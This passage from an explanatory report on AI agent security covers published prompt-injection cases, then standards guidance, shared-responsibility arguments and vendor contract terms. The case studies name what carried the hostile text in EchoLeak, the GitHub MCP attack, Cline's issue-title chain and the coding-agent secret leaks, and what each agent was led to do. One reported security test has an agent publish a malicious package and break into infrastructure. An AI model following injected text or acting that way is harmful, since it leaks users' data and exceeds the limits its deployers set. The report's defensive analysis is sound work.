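Customers probably couldn't have prevented it either. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator setting or user behaviour would have helped. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* blames the default configuration, but customers may not have been able to change it, since Reddy and Gujral mention options to restrict Copilot's outside communications only as something Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced. Before the patches, a firm could have reduced the damage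 by giving employees access to fewer files, but it couldn't have closed the route.

Reddy and Gujral argue that Microsoft could have blocked EchoLeak by strictly separating outsiders' emails from internal documents in the prompt. They suggest, for example, putting tags around outside text. This is a form of spotlighting, which usually failed against the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues. Handling outside email in a separate session with no internal documents would be much more dependable, but Copilot could not then answer questions that need both.

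### The GitHub tool server

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which their owners can make public or private. Its MCP server lets an agent work with a developer's repositories. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to this server.

The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. In the public repository they opened an issue, which is a comment or bug report that any user can write, and put instructions for an agent in it. They then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories, and published it in a proposed change to the public one. The information included the imaginary owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

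The agent could do this because the server works through the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. This gave the agent permission to read everything the developer owned and to write where anyone could see.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that a developer who checks every action carefully can avoid the attack, but the researchers suspect that many choose "always allow". The evidence on permission prompts in an earlier section makes that plausible.

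Invariant Labs found no bug in the server's code and concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server. It recommended limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, or enforcing a rule that the agent may use only one repository per session. Invariant sells software that can enforce such a rule, but the rule is simple and would have stopped this attack. It would also stop the agent from copying a fix from one project to another at a developer's request.

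The developer in this case was both user and deployer, having connected the server and typed the request. A post on the Cursor coding tool's forum, also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, extends the point to connectors for email, calendars and customer records. If a connector offers no finer control, it exposes everything the user can reach.

### Cline

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with several million installations. In December 2025, its maintainers set up an agent to respond to new issues in Cline's GitHub repository. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and could run any command on its temporary machine. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue.

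The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection*, showed how an attacker could get from an issue's title to the credentials for publishing Cline:

1. The title goes into the agent's prompt, and instructions in it lead the agent to install the attacker's software.
2. The agent's own GitHub permissions are narrow, but all the automated jobs in the repository share a cache of reusable files. The attacker's software replaces some of the files there.
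3. The job that publishes a test version of Cline every night loads the altered files, which copy its publishing tokens.
4. The tokens for test versions also work for the real product.

Cline's maintainers had applied least privilege to the agent's repository access, but the command line let an attacker reach permissions they hadn't considered. GitHub and two of the registries that distribute Cline also contributed, because GitHub shares the cache between jobs by default and those registries issue tokens for a whole publisher instead of a single product.

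When Khan tried the injection on a copy of the repository, Claude followed it every time, although the reported success rate for a single attempt against the same model is 4.7%. The most likely explanation is that Cline's software inserted the title directly into the agent's instructions. Training a model to distrust tool results helps little if the deployer puts a stranger's text in those instructions.

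Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline several more times. He published his findings on 9 February. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident, the maintainers began removing the agent and replacing the tokens within 30 minutes. But they deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version. The management page then showed no active tokens, so they believed they had finished. The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that stolen credentials still worked. Khan told Cline, which assured him that it had revoked them all.

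On 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours. Cline then released a clean version and revoked the right token. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and says that any future agent of this kind will have read-only access and no command line.

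The unauthorised release did happen, but it is less certain how the intruder obtained the token. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February and considered the issue-answering agent the most obvious way in, though he was not sure. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states more definitely that the intruder found Khan's test before he published it and used the same method. In a clarification quoted by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he ran his test only on the copy, not on Cline's repository.

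### The vendors' own coding agents

*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (Help Net Security, July 2026) reported attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that builds agents for security testing, demonstrated the attacks on the vendors' own public repositories. The hostile text was in the description of a pull request, a code change that an outsider can propose.

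Anthropic's agent read what looked like a tidy bug report, ran commands from it that an automated check had approved, and posted the output, which contained secrets, in the public discussion. Meged explained that approving a harmless-looking command and publishing its result were each reasonable decisions, but together they let an outsider read confidential data.

Anthropic paid him a bounty and fixed the flaw, and he found another route. This happened several times. By the last round, he was recovering secrets without any connection to an outside server or any trace in the logs. Each fix closed the flaw he had reported, so he didn't consider the fixes careless, but the agent could still reach the secrets.

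Google's case is different because Meged, who ran the agent, had used the security settings that Google's documentation recommends for workflows that read untrusted input. Gemini CLI failed to enforce one of the restrictions when it ran a command, and the resulting advisory has the maximum severity of 10.0. OpenAI's Codex CLI sandbox protects a list of file locations, but when several stages of a job share a folder, a later stage may trust something that an earlier one wrote there.

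### One control for each case

The table gives one control for each case that would have been enough by itself. "Analysis" marks a conclusion that no source states.

| Case | Control that would have stopped it | Who could have applied it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Keep outsiders' emails out of any prompt that contains internal documents | Microsoft, as deployer and tool provider | Reddy and Gujral say separation could have blocked it; that tags would not be enough is analysis |
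| GitHub tool server | Limit the agent to one repository per session | The developer who connected the server | Invariant Labs |
| Cline, theft of the token | Give the agent no command line and no way to write files | Cline, as deployer | Khan recommends this; that it would have stopped the theft is analysis, and assumes the intruder came in through the agent |
| Cline, altered release | Revoke the stolen token on 9 February, and test that it no longer works | Cline, as holder of the token | Analysis, from Rizwan's account |
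| Anthropic's coding agent | Keep secrets out of reach of the job that reads strangers' pull requests | Anthropic, as deployer | Analysis |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Enforce the operator's restriction when the command runs | Google, as tool provider | Help Net Security reports the failure; that enforcement would have been enough is analysis |

The choices benefit from hindsight, and most of the cases lacked more than one control. For example, Cline would also have been safe if the nightly job hadn't used the shared cache. The table doesn't list any company solely as the model vendor, because no vendor can promise that its model will ignore hostile text.

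The controls in the table mostly remove a permission or keep data apart, because fixes that block only one route of attack have often failed. OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak is another example. In that attack, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, an email made ChatGPT add private data to a web address and open it. OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to alter addresses. Zvika Babo of the security company Radware then found that an attacker could supply a set of finished addresses and have ChatGPT open them in an order that spelled out the data. He reported this second attack, ZombieAgent, in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. ZombieAgent worked because the first fix still let ChatGPT both read the mailbox and open addresses from a stranger's email.

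### A flaw in the product or a mistake by the customer?

Vendors have often treated an injection as a vulnerability when it made their own hosted service leak data. Microsoft listed EchoLeak in CVE, the public register of known software flaws, even though only Microsoft runs the affected service (GCVE, 2025). It did the same for another Copilot flaw in October 2025, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025). OpenAI fixed the flaws behind both ChatGPT attacks, and Anthropic paid for Meged's findings.

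Google has fixed one reported problem and left another, of a different kind, to its customers. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a calendar invitation with instructions for Gemini in its description. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini copied details of private meetings into a new event, which the attacker could see in many companies' set-ups. Google has since fixed this flaw. The article also reports a finding by the security company XM Cyber that someone with minimal permissions in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building agents, could take over a powerful identity that Google manages on the customer's behalf. Google said the services were "working as intended", which leaves customers to check who holds those minimal permissions. This response shows that a vendor may leave control of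 permissions to customers, but it doesn't show that Google would dismiss a prompt injection, since the Vertex AI attack wasn't one.

The case for calling an injection a product vulnerability is strongest when the vendor runs the whole service. A customer can't change Copilot's filters or the list of sites its page may load images from, and Microsoft's fix reached everyone at once. A public record also lets customers ask whether the flaw affected them. Meged criticizes vendors for paying for one bypass at a time, because this suggests that each problem is closed when the underlying exposure remains. He preferred Google's description of its Gemini CLI fix as an "Update to the Trust Model", because it treats the design as the problem.

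The argument for leaving tool permissions to the deployer is that harm can come from the way an agent combines tools. GitHub's server did what the developer's credential allowed, and no patch to the server can determine which private repositories a developer would be willing to expose. Invariant Labs make a similar argument about models, whose general training can't anticipate the security needs of every organisation. A vendor that had to prevent every harmful combination of tools would have to forbid many that customers want. Assigning a vulnerability number might also mislead customers into thinking that an update had made their own set-up safe.

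Responsibility depends mostly on whether the customer had a setting that would have worked. Customers apparently had none against EchoLeak, and Gemini CLI ignored the one it offered, so the product was at fault in both cases. Cline's case was a deployment mistake, because Cline could have withheld the command line and didn't. In the GitHub case, the developer could have restricted the agent's access, but Invariant Labs found ordinary token permissions rigid enough to get in the way of useful work. A tool provider that makes the safe setting that inconvenient shares responsibility when customers don't use it.

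People who agree that something is a vulnerability may still disagree about how severe it is. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives EchoLeak a severity of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the US National Vulnerability Database's score of 7.5. The lower score is based on the assumption that the damage stays within the flawed component, which is hard to reconcile with an assistant whose purpose is to read from a firm's mailboxes, files and chats.

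### From published cases to risk

These cases show that the attacks are possible, but not how common they are. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many agents read hostile text and how often nothing happened, and nobody publishes either number. The cases are also a selected group, because researchers look at famous products, some vendors pay them for what they find, and Aim Labs and Invariant Labs both used their reports to promote defences they sell.

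Headline counts are a poor guide to how many known attacks succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within about ten days in July. One of the four attacks used no injected text. A rival browser extension faked a user's click, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome accepted it as real. Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind, but Willison (2025), in a comment on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of leaks he had already seen in "a dozen different products". EchoLeak was new mainly because it needed no click.

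The lack of known victims is also weak evidence that there were none. The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention it, so an employee would have noticed at most a broken image. Microsoft was in the best position to search for earlier attacks and says it found no affected customers, but outsiders can't check this. GCVE lists exploitation as "none" based on an assessment made three days after the flaw became public.

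Researchers demonstrating an attack can arrange the conditions it needs. Invariant Labs owned the private data it stole, chose the user's question, and let the agent proceed. A criminal needs a victim who happens to have the right set-up, ask the right question, and hold data worth stealing. Severity scores don't account for this difference because they measure how bad an attack could be, not whether anyone has suffered one.

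Cline's case shows that real attacks are hard to measure too. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its title from another company's blog post, but the post's figure is about 4,000 downloads. One machine can download a package several times, and automated systems download many copies that no developer uses. The post stresses that developers did not consent to receiving an agent with full access to their systems. Rizwan counters that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that nobody accessed any user data. Both descriptions can be true, and the direct losses were probably small. But the intruder could have used the same token to publish malware, and nothing Cline had done would have prevented it.

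Criminals may be catching up with researchers, as *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that they were developing tools for attacking agents in this way. However, an agent with excessive permissions can do damage without an attacker. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes a security test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 read setup instructions that mentioned a nonexistent software package. The agent created a malicious package and published it in a public registry, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. A block on publishing outside the test would have prevented this, whether or not an attacker had written the instructions.

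## What do security agencies and industry bodies ask of each party?

A firm setting up an accounts assistant needs to know before an attack which precautions are its own job. Several security agencies, standards bodies and industry groups have tried to set this out. They agree that an agent should have as few permissions as possible, but agree much less about who should make sure of it. Their advice is not legally binding; the next section covers the law.

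### The Five Eyes guidance

The most official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate released on 1 May 2026. The directorate wrote it with two American agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The five countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance.

The agencies advise firms to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, or whether the firm could drop the task or do it in a less risky way.

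Taken literally, the restriction to low-risk tasks rules out the accounts assistant, which reads confidential mail and moves money. But the agencies don't define "low-risk", and they also give advice for tasks that clearly aren't, such as requiring a person's approval for high-stakes actions. Their conclusion seems to reconcile the two by advising organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, expand gradually, and put containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. CISA's (2026) release notice summarising the guidance gives milder advice, because it keeps the warning about broad access but leaves out the restriction to low-risk tasks.

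One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the accounts department's situation. An organisation wants an agent to approve purchases and deal with vendors, so it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only when it sets the agent up. Other agents come to trust this agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, the trusted agent appears to be doing its usual work, so nobody notices for some time.

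The agencies want software to check an agent's authority at each invocation, not only at start-up. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a customer-support agent's scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions. This lets the attacker into account-management functions that should have required a new check for every request. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

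However, repeating a check helps only if its result can change. The purchasing agent still has permission to approve payments, so a check on that permission alone would let the attacker's payments through every time. The database in the accounts fraud likewise accepted a valid credential. The check also has to cover the payee and the amount, or someone has to narrow the permission beforehand. The agencies ask for narrow permissions, and an appendix to the guidance limits them to the exact resources, operations and timeframes the agent needs.

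The agencies also say that agents must not be able to change their own privileges, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Both recommendations would also have helped in the incidents described earlier. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest having several agents approve them. This is less convincing, because an email that fools one agent may fool the others that read it.

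### Three meanings of "developer"

The agencies begin each main chapter by noting who should read it. The design chapter is mainly for developers, and the development chapter, which includes testing and third-party tools, is for developers and vendors. The deployment and operation chapters are for vendors and operators (deployers, in this reference). The agencies don't define "developer" or "vendor", but their advice implies that a developer builds the agent and a vendor sells it.

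If the firm builds its assistant on a bare model, it is both developer and operator, and has to work out which of the advice for developers it can follow. The chapter on development recommends training models on simulated attacks, but only the vendor of a proprietary model can do that. It also recommends an approved list of tools and versions, which is the firm's job.

The Frontier Model Forum uses "developer" mainly for the company responsible for the underlying model. The European standard discussed below uses it for anyone who creates or adapts a model or an AI system, which would include the firm. A small company therefore has to check each document's definition to know whether a requirement that developers deal with prompt injection applies to it.

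### How the Frontier Model Forum divides the work

The Forum's members are model developers. In its June 2026 brief, the Forum assigns them the ongoing work of defending models against prompt injection and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in what an agent remembers between tasks. It also expects them to anticipate how customers will use their models and to help others build safeguards.

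The Forum assigns deployers the deterministic controls, including sandboxes, least-privilege access, monitoring and audit logs. This division suits the Forum's members, because it leaves them with open-ended research and gives their customers the controls that somebody can inspect. But it also makes technical sense, because limits on a tool work whatever the model does. The six agencies, which don't sell models, want these limits too. A stronger objection is that the Forum describes what each party "can" do or has work to do on, so it would be hard to show that a vendor had fallen short.

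The Forum says that the damage from an agent's failure scales directly with the trust and permissions a user has granted. This is roughly right for somebody who installs a browsing agent on a home computer. In the accounts department, however, an administrator granted the permissions, and the database connector did not allow read and write access to be granted separately. The Forum defines users as those who "acquire and use" agents, so its user is sometimes the firm, which this reference would call the deployer. Taking "user" to mean the clerk would wrongly blame someone who chose neither the permissions nor the way they were bundled.

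The Forum also disagrees with the agencies about what agents should be used for, accepting that more skilled and risk-tolerant users may apply them to sensitive or high-stakes work. It worries more about human oversight, because users who approve actions without reading them may create only the illusion of oversight.

### Permissions and data custodians in the European standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and made it a European standard, EN 304 223, that December. It uses "shall" for what an organisation has to do to conform and "should" for recommendations. According to Wired-Gov, it builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from CISA and the UK's NCSC. Both agencies also co-wrote the Five Eyes guidance, so the two documents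 are not independent sources where they agree.

ETSI requires developers and system operators (deployers) to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function, and to assess the risk of each permission. This is the clearest rule on tool permissions in any of these documents, but it has two weaknesses. It names both parties without dividing the work between them, so if the firm buys a finished assistant, each may assume the other has done it. It also ties permissions to what the system needs rather than what the current task needs. An assistant that makes payments could hold the payment permission all day and still satisfy ETSI's rule, while the Five Eyes appendix would have the permission end when the task does.

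ETSI is unusual in giving duties to data custodians, who control access to the data an AI system uses or are responsible for the data's integrity. In the accounts department, these would include the purchasing department and the company that sells credit reports, but a stranger who emails the inbox does not seem to fit the definition.

Data custodians have to keep an inventory of their data and what it connects to, track versions and protect sensitive data from unauthorised access. Together with developers and system operators, they have to check and sanitise data and inputs. They also have to make sure the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its data.

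These duties fit training data better than the text an agent reads while it works. ETSI's rule about sensitivity refers to the data a system "was trained on", and its rule about sanitising applies when somebody designs or revises the model. The purchasing department could probably meet all of these duties without telling the assistant's software which fields in a supplier record the suppliers can edit. As an earlier section explained, the data's owner may be the only one who knows this.

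ETSI also requires developers to tell system operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators to tell users. Prompt injection is such a threat, so a model vendor that conforms to the standard has to disclose it. The clerk, as the user, is last in this chain and can do the least about the threat. The warning should at least include recommended actions, but ETSI only recommends this. It also only recommends that developers share their test results with deployers, although a firm would most want to know the attack success rate for agents like its own.

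The standard has no separate role for tool providers, so a deployer has to investigate the risks of any outside component it uses, such as a connector. If the component is poorly documented or secured, the deployer also has to justify its use in writing.

### Checks at the tool: OWASP, SANS and AWS

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its rankings of software risks, uses the term "excessive agency" for an agent having more power than it needs. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that this risk rose from sixth in OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications to third in the 2026 list. Prompt injection came first for the third time running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded incidents of it.

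In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, which backs the project, said that expert opinion and the record of real incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency. This gives some support to starting with permissions. But the categories overlap, since the accounts fraud would count as both injection and excessive agency. An investigator can also see a payment in the bank records more easily than white text in an old email.

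The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises putting authorisation in the systems that carry out an agent's requests, instead of letting the model decide what it may do. If an application posts to social media, for example, the tool that posts should require the user's approval. Similarly, a payment tool would require an accounts clerk's approval, so an assistant under an attacker's influence couldn't skip that step. Whoever builds the tool is responsible for adding this check.

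In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse and three other specialists at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published advice for companies that already have agents running or in development. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes their central rule, "The model is never the control", and reports that their top priority is denying every tool call that no policy allows. When the system is very confident, they would let low-impact actions run unattended but still send high-impact ones to a person.

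They also plan for failure in more detail than the other bodies. When an agent misbehaves, the company should immediately revoke its credentials, block its outgoing connections, disable its tools and restrict its data. Software should suspend an agent that crosses a set threshold without waiting for a person to confirm. To learn what behaviour is normal, the company should collect at least 30 days of data, starting with its riskiest agents. Help Net Security points out that those agents are running while the data is being collected. The rule about denying tool calls is useful from the first day because it doesn't depend on this data.

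Nearly all of this is work for the deployer, and AWS sells products that do some of it. In *Agentic security*, its own summary of the advice, AWS says that every agent needs its own identity and temporary, narrow credentials. AWS explains elsewhere that the permissions of an agent's main role apply to everything the agent does, and that the runtime has no setting to narrow them for a single invocation. The deployer therefore has to program the agent to request a narrower temporary credential.

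### The question NIST is still asking

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats it as an open question whether anybody can work out the smallest set of permissions an agent needs, while the other bodies all assume that somebody can. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. They also ask who may see an answer that an agent assembles from several sources, since the combination may be more sensitive than any of its parts.

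Their draft is a plan for a demonstration project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), and it doesn't assign duties to anyone. It covers agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control, and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It includes tracking where prompts and data came from to inform decisions about what an agent may do. If the project goes ahead, it could show firms how to use commercial products to build the provenance labels described earlier.

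*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received over 600 formal responses. The NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the draft had "AI". On that page in November 2026, the NCCoE offered a summary of the comments and was still inviting more.

Another part of NIST asked companies how to secure agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports support in their replies for unique credentials, narrow authorisation and very fast revocation. Several of the companies it names, including Okta and Cloudflare, sell products for managing identities and access. The respondents agree that NIST's existing guidelines on digital identity are the right foundation, but incomplete for agents.

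### Duties by party

The table translates the role names into this reference's terms. The last column lists duties that would have helped in the accounts department but that none of these bodies clearly assigns to anyone.

| Party | Main duties | Where the bodies differ | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Make models more resistant, test them, help deployers build safeguards | ETSI requires vendors to disclose threats they can't resolve; the Forum describes continuing work | A minimum level of resistance to injection |
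| Deployer | Grant minimal permissions, check calls outside the model, keep logs, plan for incidents | The Five Eyes agencies advise low-risk tasks only; the Forum accepts high-stakes use by skilled users; ETSI refers to the firm's own risk tolerance | A method for finding the minimum when the task's steps aren't known |
| Tool provider | Few direct duties; the deployer has to vet the tool | The Forum names the role but gives it no duty; OWASP's advice puts approval and authorisation in or behind the tool | Narrow credentials as the starting point |
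| Data supplier | Protect, track and check the data it controls | Only ETSI sets this out as a role with duties | Marking which text outsiders wrote |
| User | Approve consequential actions | The Forum wants users to grant and revoke permissions; the Five Eyes agencies want designers or operators to decide when approval is needed | Evidence that users can do this reliably |

The most important gaps are the missing duties of tool providers and data suppliers, because deployers can't easily make up for them. The Model Context Protocol covers some of the missing duties for tool providers, such as stating which permissions a request needs, but nobody enforces them. The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to write down who is accountable when an agent causes harm, but leave each organisation to decide who that should be.

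### The comparison with cloud computing

The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security "a shared responsibility", a phrase familiar from cloud computing, where providers and customers divide security between them. The provider protects the buildings, the hardware, and the software that keeps customers' data separate. The customer looks after its own data, accounts and permissions.

How the provider and customer divide security duties depends on the product. A firm that rents a bare server has to install the server's security updates itself. If it rents a finished email service, the provider installs the updates, but the firm still decides who can open the shared inbox.

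The comparison works well for permissions. A firm that gives its assistant an unnecessary credential for editing supplier records makes the same kind of mistake as one that gives every employee access to the payroll folder. In both cases, the technology vendor couldn't have known what the firm wanted to protect.

The comparison with cloud computing works badly for the provider's side. A cloud provider can guarantee that customers are isolated from one another because ordinary code enforces the separation. If one customer does get at another's files, the cause is a bug that the provider can usually fix for everyone. A model vendor can't guarantee in the same way that its model will obey the right person. The attack success rates in an earlier section are sometimes very low, but an injection can succeed without any bug for the vendor to fix. A deployer therefore can't rely on the vendor's half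 as a cloud customer relies on the provider's, and has to design its own half on the assumption that the vendor's will sometimes fail.

But this excuses vendors only for the model. A company that sells a finished agent also controls the software around the model, such as the connectors, the screen that displays the answers and the rules about which addresses the agent can open, so it can make firm promises about that software. For example, Microsoft could have guaranteed that Copilot's answers would never load an image from an outside address, even though it couldn't have guaranteed that Copilot would ignore the EchoLeak email.

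### The case for leaving the burden with deployers

Only the deployer knows what its agent is for and how much harm a mistake would do. The makers of a payment tool can't tell whether £5,000 is a routine invoice or half the deployer's monthly income. They also can't tell that the same agent reads strangers' email, because it was the deployer who combined the two.

The deployer's limits also keep working when the firm changes models, and they don't depend on a solution to prompt injection. AWS argues that least privilege matters at least as much for agents as for people, because agents act faster and on a larger scale. That argument applies whichever vendor trained the model.

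Broad permissions save the deployer time, so it would have little reason to refuse them if the vendor had to answer for every loss. The deployer is also the only party that can choose to keep payments away from the assistant altogether, which the Five Eyes agencies would probably prefer.

Many deployers don't do this work, however. AWS says that 80% of organizations have adopted AI but only 10% govern it, figures Help Net Security attributes to McKinsey. These figures cover AI in general, not agents, but even if the gap is much smaller for agents, many of them probably run with permissions that nobody has thought about carefully.

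### The case for safe defaults

A default setting protects even the firms that never read the guidance. If the database connector had come with read-only access and the firm had needed to request more, step 4 of the accounts fraud would have failed even if nobody in the accounts department had heard of prompt injection. The connector's makers would have to set this default only once, whereas advice to deployers works only if each firm follows it. SQL injection is a discouraging precedent for relying on advice, because better defaults were what helped, after a decade of break-ins.

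Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the default roles in a starter toolkit for AWS's AgentCore platform were too broad. An attacker who took over one agent could read other agents' memories and compromise every other AgentCore agent in the same account. After Unit 42 told AWS, AWS added a security warning about these roles to its documentation. The warning helps only customers who read it, and people who use a starter toolkit are probably the least likely to know what to change.

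People also tend to start with too much access, intending to reduce it later. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Security for AI Building Not Security for AI Buildings*, the writer admits to giving himself administrator access and narrowing it afterwards. He welcomes an AWS tool that analyses code and writes a policy for it, though AWS warns that the tool prioritises working software over minimal permissions. He still considers this better than unrestricted access, and it surely is, but the resulting policy may not meet the standard of least privilege.

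The main objection is that people switch off defaults that get in their way. An agent that isn't allowed to do anything until somebody writes a policy is safe but useless until then, and a hurried administrator may respond by allowing everything. Suppliers can make this less tempting by offering ready-made narrow permissions for common jobs, such as "read invoices" or "pay approved suppliers". AWS now lets customers deny every action at first and then allow particular tools, which is a good basis if the tools come with equally narrow permissions.

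Safe defaults are compatible with the deployer's responsibility, because it is reasonable to hold suppliers responsible for what an agent can do by default and deployers for any permissions they add. This division wouldn't settle every case. The accounts assistant needs a payment tool, so the firm has to turn payments on even if the supplier left them off, and only the firm can decide which accounts the assistant may pay and how much. But the assistant never needed to edit supplier records, and if the firm had been required to turn that permission on separately, it would probably have left it off.

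## Who bears the loss in contract and in law?

Suppose the supplier fraud succeeds and £40,000 goes to the attacker. The firm still owes the packaging supplier, because paying a criminal doesn't settle a genuine invoice. Unless the bank can recall the money or the police find the attacker, the firm has lost £40,000 and will look first to its contracts for somebody else to share the loss.

### The vendors' terms

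Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, covers OpenAI's own agents. The customer decides what access and authority an agent gets and is responsible for everything the agent does, including payments. The customer must also set appropriate limits, review the agent's actions and report payment errors to its bank. The section makes no exception for an agent that follows an attacker's instructions.

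A firm that builds an assistant on a bare model is in a similar position under more general clauses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. The tool call that pays the attacker is a model output, and the terms also make the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit its purpose and when a person should review them.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
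|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | Customer is responsible (Service terms, 14) | Customer is responsible for all activity under its account (D.5) |
| Other companies' tools | Customer uses them at its own risk (Service terms, 7) | Anthropic is not responsible (A.2) |
| Security | OpenAI will follow its stated security measures (Services Agreement, 5.1) | Reasonable care with confidential information (E.2) |
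| Quality | The service will match its documentation, and is otherwise "as is" (Services Agreement, 12) | "As is" (L.2) |
| Claims by third parties that the vendor covers | Intellectual property only (Services Agreement, 13.1) | Intellectual property only (K.1) |
| Most the vendor will normally pay for other losses | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months (Services Agreement, 14.2) | The same (L.3) |

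The Services Agreement entries come from OpenAI's May 2025 version. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. Its machine-written summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*, gives the same 12-month cap for the newer agreement. This suggests that little has changed, but a firm should read the current clauses before relying on them.

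The security promises probably don't cover prompt injection. They concern how the vendor protects its systems and its customers' information, so a break-in at the vendor's data centre might breach them. A model that follows hidden instructions has malfunctioned in a way that the vendors openly say can happen. Even if OpenAI broke its security promise, the 2025 agreement would let the customer claim indirect losses but would keep the 12-month cap unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

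An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of somebody else's claim. Both vendors offer one for intellectual property, which would help if the assistant's reply infringed a copyright, but not if the assistant sent one supplier's prices to another and the first supplier sued. Google Cloud also describes its indemnities for generative AI as covering intellectual property claims.

The customer's promise to the vendor is broader. Under Anthropic's clause K.2, the customer covers claims against Anthropic that relate to the customer's inputs. The firm's software submits the attacker's email to the model, so the email probably counts as one of the firm's inputs. If the supplier sued Anthropic over the leaked prices, the firm might have to pay for Anthropic's defence. The 12-month cap doesn't apply to indemnities. Exceptions include claims that arise from Anthropic's own breach of the law or the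 contract.

A firm that tries an agent feature still in preview has even less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for beta services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. Google Cloud limits its liability for pre-release products to $25,000, or to the agreement's ordinary limit if that is lower. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, under a clause that ConductAtlas found was still in OpenAI's business terms this year.

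### What the accounts department could recover

Suppose the firm paid its model vendor £3,600 over the past year. It could recover at most £3,600 of the £40,000, and only after showing that the vendor had broken a promise or was otherwise liable. The vendor would probably also argue that money lost to a criminal is an indirect loss, which both vendors' terms generally exclude. The firm should therefore expect to recover nothing from the model vendor for an ordinary injection.

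OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* set rules for developers who connect their services to ChatGPT, including through MCP servers, but the firm isn't a party to that agreement and normally couldn't sue under it. The firm needs promises directly from the tool provider, for example that a read-only credential exists, that results identify the authenticated sender, and that the provider will announce changes to a tool in advance. A specific promise is more useful than a general assurance of good security because the firm can prove a breach from a log or a test.

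### European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include software that sorts job applicants or assesses a person's creditworthiness, but not an assistant that pays suppliers. The recruiter's scoring model in David C's example, which reads CVs from strangers, would count as high-risk.

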